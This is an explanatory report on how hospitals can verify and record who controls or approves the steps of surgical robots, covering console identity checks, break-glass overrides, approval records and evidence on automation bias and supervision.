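A false alarm that locks out the right surgeon would seem to break the second requirement, because the check has failed and the operation has stopped. The guideline does not specify what should happen when the check correctly detects an impostor at the controls. Stopping the procedure may then be safest, but only if someone at the bedside can take over.

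The guideline also recommends that the robot end the session if the network no longer detects communication between the console and the robot. The hospital therefore already needs a plan for losing the remote surgeon, and it can use that plan when an identity check fails. Wang and colleagues require both sites to have access to technical staff trained in remote procedures, including fail-safe drills, but their guideline does not cover clinical staffing.

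A lock should also be easy to reverse. Intuitive Surgical says that some faults on the da Vinci Si require staff to remove every instrument and restart the system, and that the console loses its video during the restart. An identity check should never trigger a fault of that kind.

### The emergency override and its audit

Hospitals already use emergency overrides for patient records. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes a "break-glass" procedure that lets a clinician bypass access controls in an emergency. The clinician must give a reason, the system automatically logs the access, and someone reviews it later.

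An override for a surgical robot would need to be fast, because nobody should have to type an explanation while a patient is bleeding. One button near the patient could restore control immediately, and the team could record the reason after the operation. Someone other than the person at the console should press the button, so that someone who has taken the surgeon's place cannot clear their own alarm.

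The override should let the operation continue, but the log should record the operator's identity as unconfirmed. It should also record the failed check, who overrode it and when. If a later fingerprint confirms the surgeon's identity, the system should add that result without deleting the earlier entries.

The threshold determines whether anyone can realistically review the overrides. A hospital with 1,000 robotic operations a year and false alarms in 1 per cent of them would have about ten to review. With nine false alarms per operation, it would have about 9,000, and the review would soon become a formality.

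### A response for each phase

Locking the console makes sense before the operation, but a failed check should not automatically stop the instruments once they are inside the patient. The robot may detect that the jaws are closed, but that does not show whether they are holding an artery, a needle or nothing. A person who can see the operation should therefore decide whether to pause.

| Phase | Recommended response to a failed check |
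|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | Keep the console locked. Let the surgeon try again or use the non-biometric alternative. If doubt remains, delay the operation. |
| Patient anaesthetised, no instruments inside | Keep the console locked while a named senior colleague confirms the surgeon's identity in person. |
| Instruments inside, nothing bleeding or held | Tell the circulating nurse and ask for a fingerprint at the next natural pause. Stop the instruments only if the team cannot confirm who is operating. |
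| Instrument holding a vessel or other tissue, or active bleeding | Tell the nurse but leave the surgeon in control. Ask for the second check once the patient is stable. If the operator is an impostor, get another surgeon to take over before releasing the tissue. |
| Planned change of operator | Leave control with the current surgeon until the next one passes the check. |
| Remote surgeon reports instrument movements they are not making | Press the emergency stop at the bedside and follow the plan for losing the remote surgeon. |

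In the last case, the surgeon's report is much stronger evidence than an unusual movement score, and leaving the robot running could be more dangerous than a weakened grip.

One objection is that an easy override defeats the check, and experience with patient records supports this. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which an emergency override had become a normal way to get access. Staff used it to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The override had been used by 12,298 people, about 45 per cent of all users.

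The same could happen in an operating room. A nurse who has pressed the override button for 50 false alarms will probably press it for the next alarm without looking up. Reducing false alarms, reviewing overrides regularly and investigating any team that uses the button unusually often would all help. Making the override harder to use would also discourage abuse, but it would put the patient at risk every time the software rejected the right surgeon.

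During the operation, the check does little to stop a colleague from taking over if the team is willing to vouch for them. The override records that someone vouched for the operator, which may deter a casual substitution. If the whole team has agreed to the substitution, it will come to light only if someone outside the room reads the log and asks why the surgeon's identity was never confirmed.

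## Approving a step that the robot will carry out itself

In teleoperation, an identity check only has to establish whose hands are on the controls. When the robot carries out a step itself, the surgeon approves the step beforehand and stops it if it goes wrong. Approval may take only a second, and a button press leaves almost no pattern of movement to recognise. To trace the step to a person, a hospital has to record who approved it and exactly what they approved.

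### Two robots in use

TSolution One, the bone-milling robot, and AquaBeam, the prostate water jet, both follow a plan that the surgeon has settled before the cutting starts.

| Stage | Bone milling with TSolution One | Water-jet surgery with AquaBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the operation, the surgeon chooses an implant and positions it on a three-dimensional model made from a CT scan | During the operation, the surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image and leaves out structures that the patient needs for continence and ejaculation |
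| Registration | The team fixes the leg to the robot, and the surgeon touches points on the exposed bone with a probe so that the software can line up bone and model | The surgeon lines up the ultrasound image with the handpiece that carries the nozzle |
| Approval | The surgeon confirms the plan and the registration, then starts the cutter | The surgeon confirms the contour, then presses a foot pedal |
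| Execution | The robot mills the planned shape | The nozzle moves along the prostate while the software adjusts the jet to follow the contour |
| Stop | The surgeon presses a stop button; the robot also pauses if the bone moves too far | The surgeon lifts the foot off the pedal |

The two robots differ in what happens if the surgeon does nothing. The milling robot carries on until it finishes, it detects a problem, or someone stops it. The water jet runs only while the pedal is down, so it stops if the surgeon faints or walks away, but it keeps running if the surgeon looks elsewhere with a foot still on the pedal.

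Registration deserves as much attention as the plan. In its simplest form, the software takes points p_i on the scan and the matching points q_i that the surgeon touched, and looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σ |R p_i + t − q_i|²

The distance left between the touched points and the model after the best fit measures how well they match at those points, but the rest of the bone may still be out of place. If the model is rotated by one degree, a cut 50 millimetres from the centre of rotation lands about 0.9 millimetres off.

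A surgeon approves a bone-cutting plan in two parts, often days apart. The first is the shape of the cut, and the second is the match between the model and the patient's leg on the operating table. Approving the shape does not cover the match, so a surgeon can approve an excellent plan that the robot then carries out in slightly the wrong place.

In *Mini-review on Human-centered Assurance in Robot-assisted Orthopedics and Neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) contrast the effort put into autonomy with the "comparatively little thought" given to how surgeons can oversee it, although surgeons keep full legal and ethical responsibility for the outcome.

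Both robots have a plan that a surgeon can inspect. Mathias Unberath, one of Cho's co-authors, contrasted such robots with newer machines at a conference in November, according to Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026). A machine that executes a fixed plan can be judged largely on its precision and repeatability, but one that chooses its next move from what its cameras show also has to be tested across the range of anatomy and situations it may meet. The surgeon may have no complete plan to approve in advance for a machine of this newer kind.

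### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiments

The best-known machine of the second kind is SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), which Kim, Chen and colleagues, a team led from Johns Hopkins University, described in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. Without human intervention, it clipped and cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery, the two tubes that hold the gallbladder in place, on all eight pig gallbladders tested. The organs had already been removed from the animals, and none had been used in its training.

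*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists, in order, the 17 tasks that made up the work. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, then places three clips on the left tube and cuts it. After each clip and after the cut, the instrument returns to a starting position for a new clip or a change of tool. The robot then repeats the clips, cut and returns on the right tube. The total is one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns.

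According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a deeplearning.ai summary of the research, the robot's planning program processes the five latest camera images every three seconds and issues an instruction in words, such as "place second clip on left tube". A second program turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the planner detects a mistake, it replaces the instruction with a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The robot pauses while people load clips or change tools.

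The robot corrected itself an average of six times per gallbladder, ZME Science reported. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show the clip applier heading for both tubes at once and the planner redirecting it to one. The planner chose the right next task 97 per cent of the time. It made a decision every three seconds, so it made about three errors every five minutes. Many of these may have been harmless errors about when one task ended and the next began, since the robot still finished every operation.

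Eight successes out of eight is a small sample, statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69 per cent. The organs also did not bleed or move with breathing. The robot was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison.

Three details in Hansen and colleagues' account of the training data matter for anyone designing an approval:

- People had already dissected the tissue until both tubes were clearly visible. In a patient, this is where much of the difficulty lies, and the robot did none of it.
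- The researchers excluded about 10 per cent of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct.
- The task names refer to the "left tube" and the "right tube". The left one is *typically* the cystic duct.

A surgeon who approves "clip the left tube" has agreed that the robot should clip the tube on the left of the screen. Whether that tube is the cystic duct is a separate judgement. Before the robot begins, someone must also decide whether this patient's anatomy is ordinary enough to let it start.

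Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the surgeon would be a supervisor who could always stop the robot and finish by hand. That description leaves open whether the robot should also wait for permission before it cuts.

### From dead tissue to live animals

Some of this work has moved to living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained software on 849 recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits with hand-held instruments. They then let the software control two robot arms in four other rabbits, with an electrical cutting tool switched on. The robot completed three operations. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot before it began, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

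The surgeon had to press a key to move the robot into each of the operation's four phases: approaching the appendix to grasp it, lifting it, approaching to cut, and cutting. Yee and colleagues had built software to recognise the phase from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's selection in only 24.6 per cent of the control steps. In an earlier test on a rabbit cadaver, the software had jumped ahead to the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds.

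The surgeon's keypress kept the robot from acting on a badly wrong estimate of how far the operation had progressed. This is the strongest experimental evidence so far for making a robot wait between steps. However, the researchers used keypresses because their software had failed, and they did not compare ways of giving approval.

The electrical cutting also had to meet five conditions. The software's request had to be strong enough and occur twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator interlock had to allow the cutting. The jaws were closed for all 10.8 seconds of cutting under software control. None of the five conditions checks what the jaws are closed on or who is operating the interlock.

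Unberath also showed a robot performing part of a gallbladder operation on a live pig. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two gallbladder removals in live pigs by human-shaped robots, but surgeons controlled the robots. The team clipped the duct and artery with ordinary keyhole instruments because no suitable clip applier existed for the robots.

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is now funding work on robots that would need even less help. It has committed up to $175.3 million over five years to seven teams. Four are building robots to remove clots from the brain after a stroke, a fifth is building a virtual testbed for those robots, and two are developing tiny robots that work inside the body. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* dates the announcement to 6 August 2026 and calls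 the awards grants, but ARPA-H calls them contracts and makes the money depend on milestones.

After two years, the teams have to show autonomous abilities on a bench or in a biological model, and after five, complete autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers. The milestones don't include treating patients. But the programme is meant to bring stroke surgery to places without specialists, so a doctor who approves such an intervention may be far away or unable to do it by hand. Stopping the robot and taking over would then be a much weaker safeguard than in Krieger's description.

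### Approving the plan, the step or the action

Approving the whole plan at the start makes sense for a milling robot because the bone is rigid, the surgeon can inspect the complete shape beforehand, and the robot can detect movement that would make the plan wrong. Soft tissue changes with every clip, so a surgeon who approves everything at the start approves the final cut before seeing whether the clips are in the right place.

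SRT-H's sequence shows how quickly the number of approvals grows as each one covers less.

| What the surgeon approves | Approvals per gallbladder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole clipping and cutting phase | 1 | The surgeon approves both cuts before seeing the clips |
| The choice of each tube, then each cut | 4 | The robot has to stay on the chosen tube for three clips |
| Every clip and every cut | 8 | Six of the prompts look much the same |
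| Every decision by the planner | About 100 in five minutes | Nobody could judge them all |

Four approvals seem best for this operation. Before the first clip on each tube, the surgeon confirms which tube it is. Before each cut, the surgeon checks that all three clips are in place and that the scissors will close between the second and the third. These are different checks, and a mistake in either can seriously injure the patient. Returning an instrument to its starting position needs supervision but hardly needs separate approval.

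Another approach would be to request the surgeon's approval only when the software is uncertain. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes systems that already share control between surgeon and robot in this way. This approach would further reduce the number of prompts, but the software would not request approval in the most dangerous case, when it is confident but wrong. Uncertainty is therefore better used to add approvals than to decide which ones to skip.

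### When an approval lapses, and who may give it

An approval should last only as long as the situation the surgeon judged, so a fixed time limit is a poor way to end it. A bone plan can stay valid for days if the patient's condition hasn't changed, but the registration becomes invalid as soon as the leg slips in its clamp. In prostate surgery, a shift of the ultrasound probe or the handpiece should cancel the approval of the contour. In gallbladder surgery, an approval should lapse if blood hides the tube, the camera moves, the tissue tears or the surgeon takes manual control.

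Some movement is part of the procedure. In Hansen and colleagues' protocol, the operator relaxes the gallbladder's neck after each clip to avoid damaging it, then pulls it taut again. If any change in the picture cancelled the approval, the surgeon would have to approve all three clips separately. To avoid this, the software would have to track the chosen tube as it moves and request approval again if it lost track. A time limit is still useful as a backup because the software can fail to detect a change.

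The surgeon's approval should set limits within which the robot can correct itself, and any correction beyond them should need a new approval. A robot that misses the duct by a few millimetres and tries again is still doing what the surgeon approved, but it should need new approval to switch to a different tube. Asking the surgeon to approve every correction would have added six prompts to the average SRT-H operation.

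The approver should have privileges for both the procedure and the robot's autonomous function, because a surgeon who has teleoperated the same machine may not be able to judge its plans. They should also be able to finish the step by hand, or have someone beside the patient who can. A trainee could propose a target for the attending surgeon to approve. A company technician who helped prepare a bone plan should not be able to approve it, however well they know the software.

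With the water jet, one person could draw the contour and another could hold the pedal. The hospital should record both people, since the first decided what to remove and the second could have stopped the jet.

### Tying a named person to one plan

A fingerprint at log-in should not count as the surgeon's approval of everything the robot does afterwards. In October, Gervais (2026) made a similar argument about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, in *What proof of human presence must mean*. He argued that biometric verification has to establish that a human is present and link that person's deliberate approval to a specific action. The article, published in the trade publication Biometric Update, is an industry view, not a finding about surgery.

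iProov, which sells biometric face verification, takes a similar line. It argues that oversight needs a person with the authority to decide, enough context for a real choice, and a timestamped record tied to a verified identity, according to Biometric Update. The company has an obvious interest in the third condition. The second is the hardest to meet in an operating room, and no biometric can supply it.

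Online payments offer a more concrete model. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for log-in standards, describes a system that Mastercard and Google have introduced for purchases by AI agents. The system puts the customer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction into one tamper-resistant record. For a surgical robot, the record would contain the surgeon's verified identity, the approved plan and what the robot then did.

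A manufacturer could build this from established methods:

1. The software saves the proposed step as a file. The file contains the patient, the target, the image the surgeon will see, the limits on movement and the conditions that cancel the approval.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The console shows the surgeon the proposal. The surgeon approves it by scanning a finger, and a match unlocks a secret digital key that belongs to that surgeon alone.
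4. The key signs the hash, together with the time and a number that the system will never use again.
5. Before moving, the robot recalculates the hash from the file it is about to execute and checks the signature. It refuses if they do not match, if the approval has lapsed or if the number has appeared before.

If someone changes even one coordinate after the surgeon approves the step, the hash no longer matches. The one-time number prevents anyone from reusing an earlier approval. The record never includes the fingerprint itself, which reduces the privacy problem.

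The screen is the weak point in this approval. If it shows the clip on the cystic duct but the file places it on another tube, the surgeon will give a valid signature for a step they never saw. The software should therefore draw the picture from the same file the robot will execute.

Scanning a finger is easier when approving a step than during teleoperation, because the surgeon at the console does not have to hold the controls while the robot prepares its next step. For bone milling, the surgeon can sign the plan with bare hands at a planning workstation. Confirming the registration is harder because the surgeon is gowned and gloved by then. An iris reader could work, or a nurse could record who pressed a sterile-covered button.

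### An approval record for one clip

Suppose the attending surgeon from the earlier gallbladder example now supervises a robot that places clips itself. The robot is ready to put the first clip on the left tube. The surgeon marks the cystic duct on a still image, checks the proposed position and scans a finger. The record might look like this, with all details invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
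| Proposed step | First of three clips on the left tube |
| Surgeon's identification | Cystic duct, marked on image 18306 |
| Limits | One clip, within 3 mm of the proposed position; jaws not to close on any other structure |
| Approved by | Attending surgeon, by fingerprint at 10:42:05; privileges valid for this procedure and function |
| Hash of the plan | 9C41…7E20 |
| Lapses | At 10:43:05, or at once if the software loses track of the duct, blood covers it or the surgeon takes control |
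| Result | Clip closed at 10:42:31, 1 mm from the proposed position, after one self-correction |

After a surgeon approves clipping one tube, the clip applier may at first move toward two, as it did in one of the SRT-H videos. The approval still holds if the software corrects the movement before the jaws close. If the jaws are about to close on both tubes, the robot should stop and ask again.

The surgeon's own identification of the structure is the most valuable line in the record, because "approved" alone would show only that somebody agreed to something. If the record says "cystic duct" next to a saved image with the surgeon's mark on it, a colleague can check that judgement later and see whether the surgeon marked the main bile duct by mistake.

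### When approval becomes a habit

The more often a robot asks for approval, the less carefully surgeons are likely to consider each answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robot picks the wrong tube in one operation in 500 and asks for eight approvals per operation. Surgeons would then answer about 4,000 prompts for each one they should refuse, and pressing "yes" may become a habit. Clinicians also sometimes accept a machine's wrong suggestion even when they are not tired of being asked.

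The time between approvals matters as well as their number. The three successful rabbit operations took between 15 and 34 seconds of robot control, so the four phases lasted about four to nine seconds each on average. A surgeon can press a key in that time but can hardly reconsider the anatomy. Requiring a fingerprint at each phase would mostly have slowed the surgeon down.

Four approvals instead of eight would still mean about 2,000 prompts for each wrong tube. Cutting the number helps, but it can't solve the problem when errors are this rare. The timing and content of the prompts probably matter more. The robot already has to pause while someone loads a clip or fits the scissors, so an approval then adds little time and comes when the surgeon has no movement to follow.

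The surgeon could also mark the duct before the software shows its own choice. The robot would go ahead only if the two choices matched. This takes a few seconds longer than pressing "yes", but a surgeon cannot do it without looking at the anatomy, and a mismatch would stop the robot even if the surgeon expected none. The check would fail if the surgeon and the software made the same mistake, which is most likely when the anatomy is misleading.

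Such a design may sound more demanding without working. A manufacturer could test it in a simulator by having the robot occasionally propose the wrong tube late in a long session and counting how many surgeons approve it.

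## Supervising the robot: what the evidence shows

In 2026, Morais, Godbole and colleagues reported a still-image version of such a test in *Surgical Endoscopy*. They showed 19 surgeons 20 frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The overlays imitated an AI system's advice, and some were wrong.

In STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), the surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (60.6 per cent) and 76.9 per cent of the correct ones, a difference of only about 16 percentage points.

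STITCHES also gives the surgeons' overall accuracy as 65.4 per cent. If that figure counts both the correct suggestions they accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, there must have been about 160 correct suggestions. The first row below is a reconstruction based on that assumption.

| Suggestion | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong | 43 | 28 | 71 |

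Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have been right 160 times out of 231 (69 per cent). The surgeons were right slightly less often. Their checking still had some value because, although they refused 37 good cuts, they stopped 28 wrong ones, and a wrong cut usually harms a patient more than a delay does.

The trade-off looks much worse when errors are rare. Suppose a robot proposes the wrong tube once in 500 proposals and surgeons respond as they did in this experiment. They would still let a wrong proposal through about once in 825 proposals, and they would refuse more than 290 correct proposals for each wrong one they stopped.

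The 16-point gap is uncertain. Even if every decision were independent, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points, and the decisions were not independent because the same 19 surgeons made them all. Still frames also leave out much of what a surgeon uses to identify a structure. In an operation, the surgeon can pull on the tissue, move the camera and follow a duct to see where it joins another, which should make some errors easier to spot. But nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, which ought to make anyone suspicious. A robot good enough to sell would be wrong far less often, so its supervisor would have less reason to check carefully.

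### Deference or ordinary error

A high acceptance rate does not prove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. A surgeon may accept a wrong cutting line because they would have cut there anyway. To identify automation bias, researchers have to know what the surgeon would have decided alone.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, once alone and once with AI support. The AI improved their performance overall but also produced an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, which counts only cases where wrong advice overturned an expert's initially correct judgement. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a similar figure from a study of a computerised diagnostic system, in which clinicians gave up their own correct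 decision for the system's wrong one in 6 per cent of cases.

These rates are far below 60.6 per cent partly because they measure something narrower. They also make it likely that some of the 43 wrong acceptances were ordinary mistakes about anatomy rather than deference to the machine. The patient is no better off either way, but the remedy is different. A surgeon who defers to the machine needs a better approval screen, while one who can't find the cystic duct needs more training before supervising a robot.

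Other results show much stronger deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

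| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Aubreville likewise found that experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. Letting only senior surgeons supervise a robot would therefore reduce the problem without solving it. The ten correct suggestions at the start also fairly imitate how trust in a robot would grow, since a surgeon might watch hundreds of well-placed clips before the first bad one.

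Clinicians also accept automated errors outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which they accepted a quarter of the automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Unnecessary drug treatment followed in 10 per cent of cases.

When the pathologists abandoned a right judgement because of wrong AI advice, time pressure appeared to make the resulting errors larger, though it did not make these reversals more frequent. It also pulled their estimates closer to the AI's. A surgeon who has to approve a clip while a vessel is bleeding would be under that kind of pressure.

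### Why watching is harder than doing

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of industrial processes automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited earlier vigilance research, which found that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Placing a clip takes seconds, so a surgeon who supervises one short step may never reach that limit. The limit matters more when a robot works alone for an hour, or when a surgeon supervises the same uneventful step several times a day.

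Engineers install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet they also ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the machine works faster than a person can think, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, which may be after a surgical robot has already cut with its scissors.

Takeover, when the surgeon resumes manual control, adds another difficulty. Someone who has only watched a process must first work out how it has been behaving and what it is likely to do next, often when things are already going wrong, whereas someone who has been controlling it by hand already knows. For example, a surgeon who has watched a robot dissect around the gallbladder knows only what was visible on the screen, and not where the tissue is stuck or how it moves when pulled, as they would after dissecting by hand.

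Atkins, Jiang and colleagues (*Saccadic delays on targets while watching videos*, 2012) measured one small part of the difference between doing a task and watching it. Seventeen people, none of them chosen for surgical skill, used a long keyhole grasper to move a peg between coloured dishes inside a training box. At least two weeks later, they watched videos of the same task while a tracker recorded their eye movements. When they did the task, they looked at the next dish before moving towards it. When they watched, their eyes started moving towards it about 600 milliseconds later, in 96.3 per cent of the movements.

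Atkins and colleagues suggest that the watchers were following the tool because they had no movement of their own to plan. The delay might be shorter for a supervisor looking for errors, which nobody asked these participants to do. Still, someone following the instrument tip will see where it is going later than the person steering it, and 0.6 seconds is a large part of the time it takes to close the instrument's jaws.

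### Noticing that the robot has gone wrong

Supervisors also differ in what they treat as a sign of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a mobile robot explore an area and could intervene at any time. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators let it work alone for longer, then intervened when they saw it failing or navigating inefficiently.

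Obvious signs of trouble, such as a pause, are a poor guide to danger in surgery. A robot that stops because it can't find the duct has failed fairly safely, but one that mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct may clip it smoothly, with no pause for a novice to notice.

Driving researchers call a failure silent when the automation goes wrong without a warning. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* classifies such failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. A surgical robot's maker could similarly measure the time between the first visible sign of a wrong movement and the injury it would cause. If scissors would close on the wrong tube two seconds after they start towards it, the surgeon has two seconds to see the movement, recognise the mistake and press the stop button. A surgeon who usually needs three seconds would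 usually be too late to prevent the injury, however conscientious they are.

The driving study also used failures of widely varying severity, because people who repeatedly face the same few failures soon get good at handling those in particular. A simulator test for surgeons would need similar variety. Otherwise, a surgeon could pass by learning a predictable failure, such as the robot always going wrong at the third clip.

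Eye movements might show whether a supervisor is checking in the right place. In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath asked 22 people with a background in medical imaging or image processing to judge how well software had aligned a scan with an X-ray. The task resembles a surgeon's check of the registration before a robot mills bone. People who looked more often and for longer at the mismatched areas judged the alignment more accurately. The spread of their gaze across the image made no significant difference.

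The eye tracker failed so often that Cho and colleagues had to exclude 12 of the 22 participants, partly because glasses interfered with it and partly because people shifted position. A console that used eye tracking to measure attention would need much more reliable hardware. The result also doesn't show that longer looks cause better judgements, since people who already understand the images may know where to look. It does show why confirming only that the surgeon is facing the display would be weak evidence of supervision, because the surgeon could be staring at a part of the bone that fits perfectly.

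Trust affects how closely people watch a robot, and it changes with what the robot does. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), participants supervised a robot that collected objects while they also did a tracking task. Their trust ratings averaged 7.37 after a success, 7.03 when the robot asked for help and 6.6 after a failure, so asking for help lowered trust less than failing did. Performance on the tracking task dropped below 75 per cent whenever participants interrupted the robot. A surgeon supervising a robot while talking to the anaesthetist would have a similar reason to put off intervening.

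Teleoperators can also come to trust automation more as it takes over more of the work. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), participants followed a path more accurately when the robot had more autonomy, and they trusted it more despite having less control. Their trust was reasonable because the robot was helping, but that trust becomes a risk when the same supervisor later meets a rare case in which the robot is not helping.

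### Skills that fade without practice

Bainbridge noticed that automation also erodes the skills operators need to take over, because they rarely work by hand. Yet the machine usually hands back control when something unusual has happened and the work is harder than normal. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI software that points out suspicious growths. Within months, the share of these examinations in which experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

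The colonoscopy study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time as the technology. Colonoscopy is also not surgery, and the software highlighted growths but did not move any instrument. The result makes skill loss among robot supervisors plausible, but it can't show how fast a surgeon would lose the ability to clip a duct by hand.

*AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) quotes Ehsan Jazini, a spinal surgeon, who describes teaching basic skills amid so much technology as a major concern for training programmes. This is opinion, but trainees do have the most to lose. An experienced surgeon's skills may fade while supervising a robot, but a trainee who starts by supervising may never acquire them.

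*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether a trainee's performance persists after the guidance is removed. A trainee who follows continuous prompts may finish the operation without learning the anatomy, the order of the steps or what to do if a step fails. For a robot that clips and cuts, a hospital could require each supervisor to do some of those steps by hand every month and compare the results over time. The colonoscopy figures do not show how many steps would be enough.

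### The case for sharing the work

Surgeons also make errors, and theirs may differ from a machine's, so this evidence does not mean they should do everything by hand. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* notes that autonomy in surgery rarely covers a whole procedure. Designers can give the robot one subtask and leave the next to the surgeon.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from stitching. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) reports that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), an experimental system, placed 94.74 per cent of its stitches accurately when it worked alone. When a surgeon stepped in for 25 per cent of the work, based on the robot's confidence, accuracy rose to 98.1 per cent.

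Misses fell from about 5.3 per cent to 1.9 per cent. If the surgeon had taken over a random quarter of the stitches and placed them all perfectly, misses would have fallen only to about 3.9 per cent. The robot's confidence therefore seems to have directed the surgeon towards the stitches most likely to go wrong, assuming the two sets of stitches were equally difficult. The remaining misses probably include stitches that the robot placed confidently in the wrong spot.

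*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that, in a study with four pigs, STAR joined pieces of intestine with more consistent needle placement and stitch spacing than expert surgeons. If a machine is more consistent than an expert at a step, the expert could make the result worse by repeatedly interrupting it.

Software advice can also help surgeons. *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety* tested software that highlights anatomy during keyhole gallbladder removal. Trainee surgeons who used it chose safer points at which to start the dissection. Without it, trainees with five or six years of postgraduate experience identified the gallbladder's surface correctly only 62 per cent of the time. When surgeons make that many errors unaided, good advice could prevent more errors than automation bias causes. Whether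 it does depends on how often the advice is wrong, so a hospital needs to know the software's error rate for its own patients.

Robots can also take over work that distracts from the main task. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) reviews experiments in which software steered the camera or suctioned blood while a person operated. Workload fell in several, and in one, automatic camera control cut task time by almost 25 per cent. A badly aimed camera is annoying but easy to correct, so camera control is a good place for autonomy to begin. The experiments used simulations, models and tissue outside the body.

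How much supervision is worthwhile depends on the task. In two surgical experiments, *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found that a robot made a simple horizontal incision best with minimal human supervision. As tasks became more complex, closer human involvement improved the result but took longer. This supports having the robot ask for approval before it makes a cut on the duct, but letting it return an instrument on its own.

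The argument for sharing control between surgeon and robot still lacks evidence about outcomes, which patients would care about most. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, favour robots that understand and enhance the surgeon over robots that replace the surgeon. But their search, which ran to March 2021, found no study of how full or partial autonomy affected patients' outcomes. Straighter stitches should lead to fewer leaks, but a trial would have to confirm this.

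### Which remedies work

Designers can reduce automation bias in several ways but cannot reliably remove it, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. The paper lists heavy workload, complex tasks and lack of time among the conditions that make the bias more likely. All three can occur at once in an operating room.

A robot could display how sure it is of its choice, but *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability given to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify. STAR's results suggest that the robot's uncertainty is better used to decide when the surgeon should take over. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies this idea to a da Vinci research robot that manipulates soft tissue and requests human help when its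 uncertainty is high. If the human decides when to step in instead, they must monitor the robot constantly and accurately predict what it will do next.

The robot's requests should add to the approvals before each cut, not replace them. They may also make surgeons less careful about those approvals if surgeons start to assume that all is well when the robot makes no request.

Surgeons who mark the duct before they see the robot's choice may still be swayed by it when it is wrong. In the pathology experiment, experts also made independent judgements first, and wrong advice still led them to reverse some correct ones. The experiment did not test judging first as a remedy, but it suggests that the software should not let surgeons quietly change their first mark to match the robot's.

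A second opinion can reveal errors that the first judge missed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated AI answers about 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57 per cent of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59 per cent the other way. When they had erred at first, it was more often by accepting plausible but wrong reasoning. No expert answer is available during an operation, but a second surgeon could independently mark the duct for the riskiest cuts.

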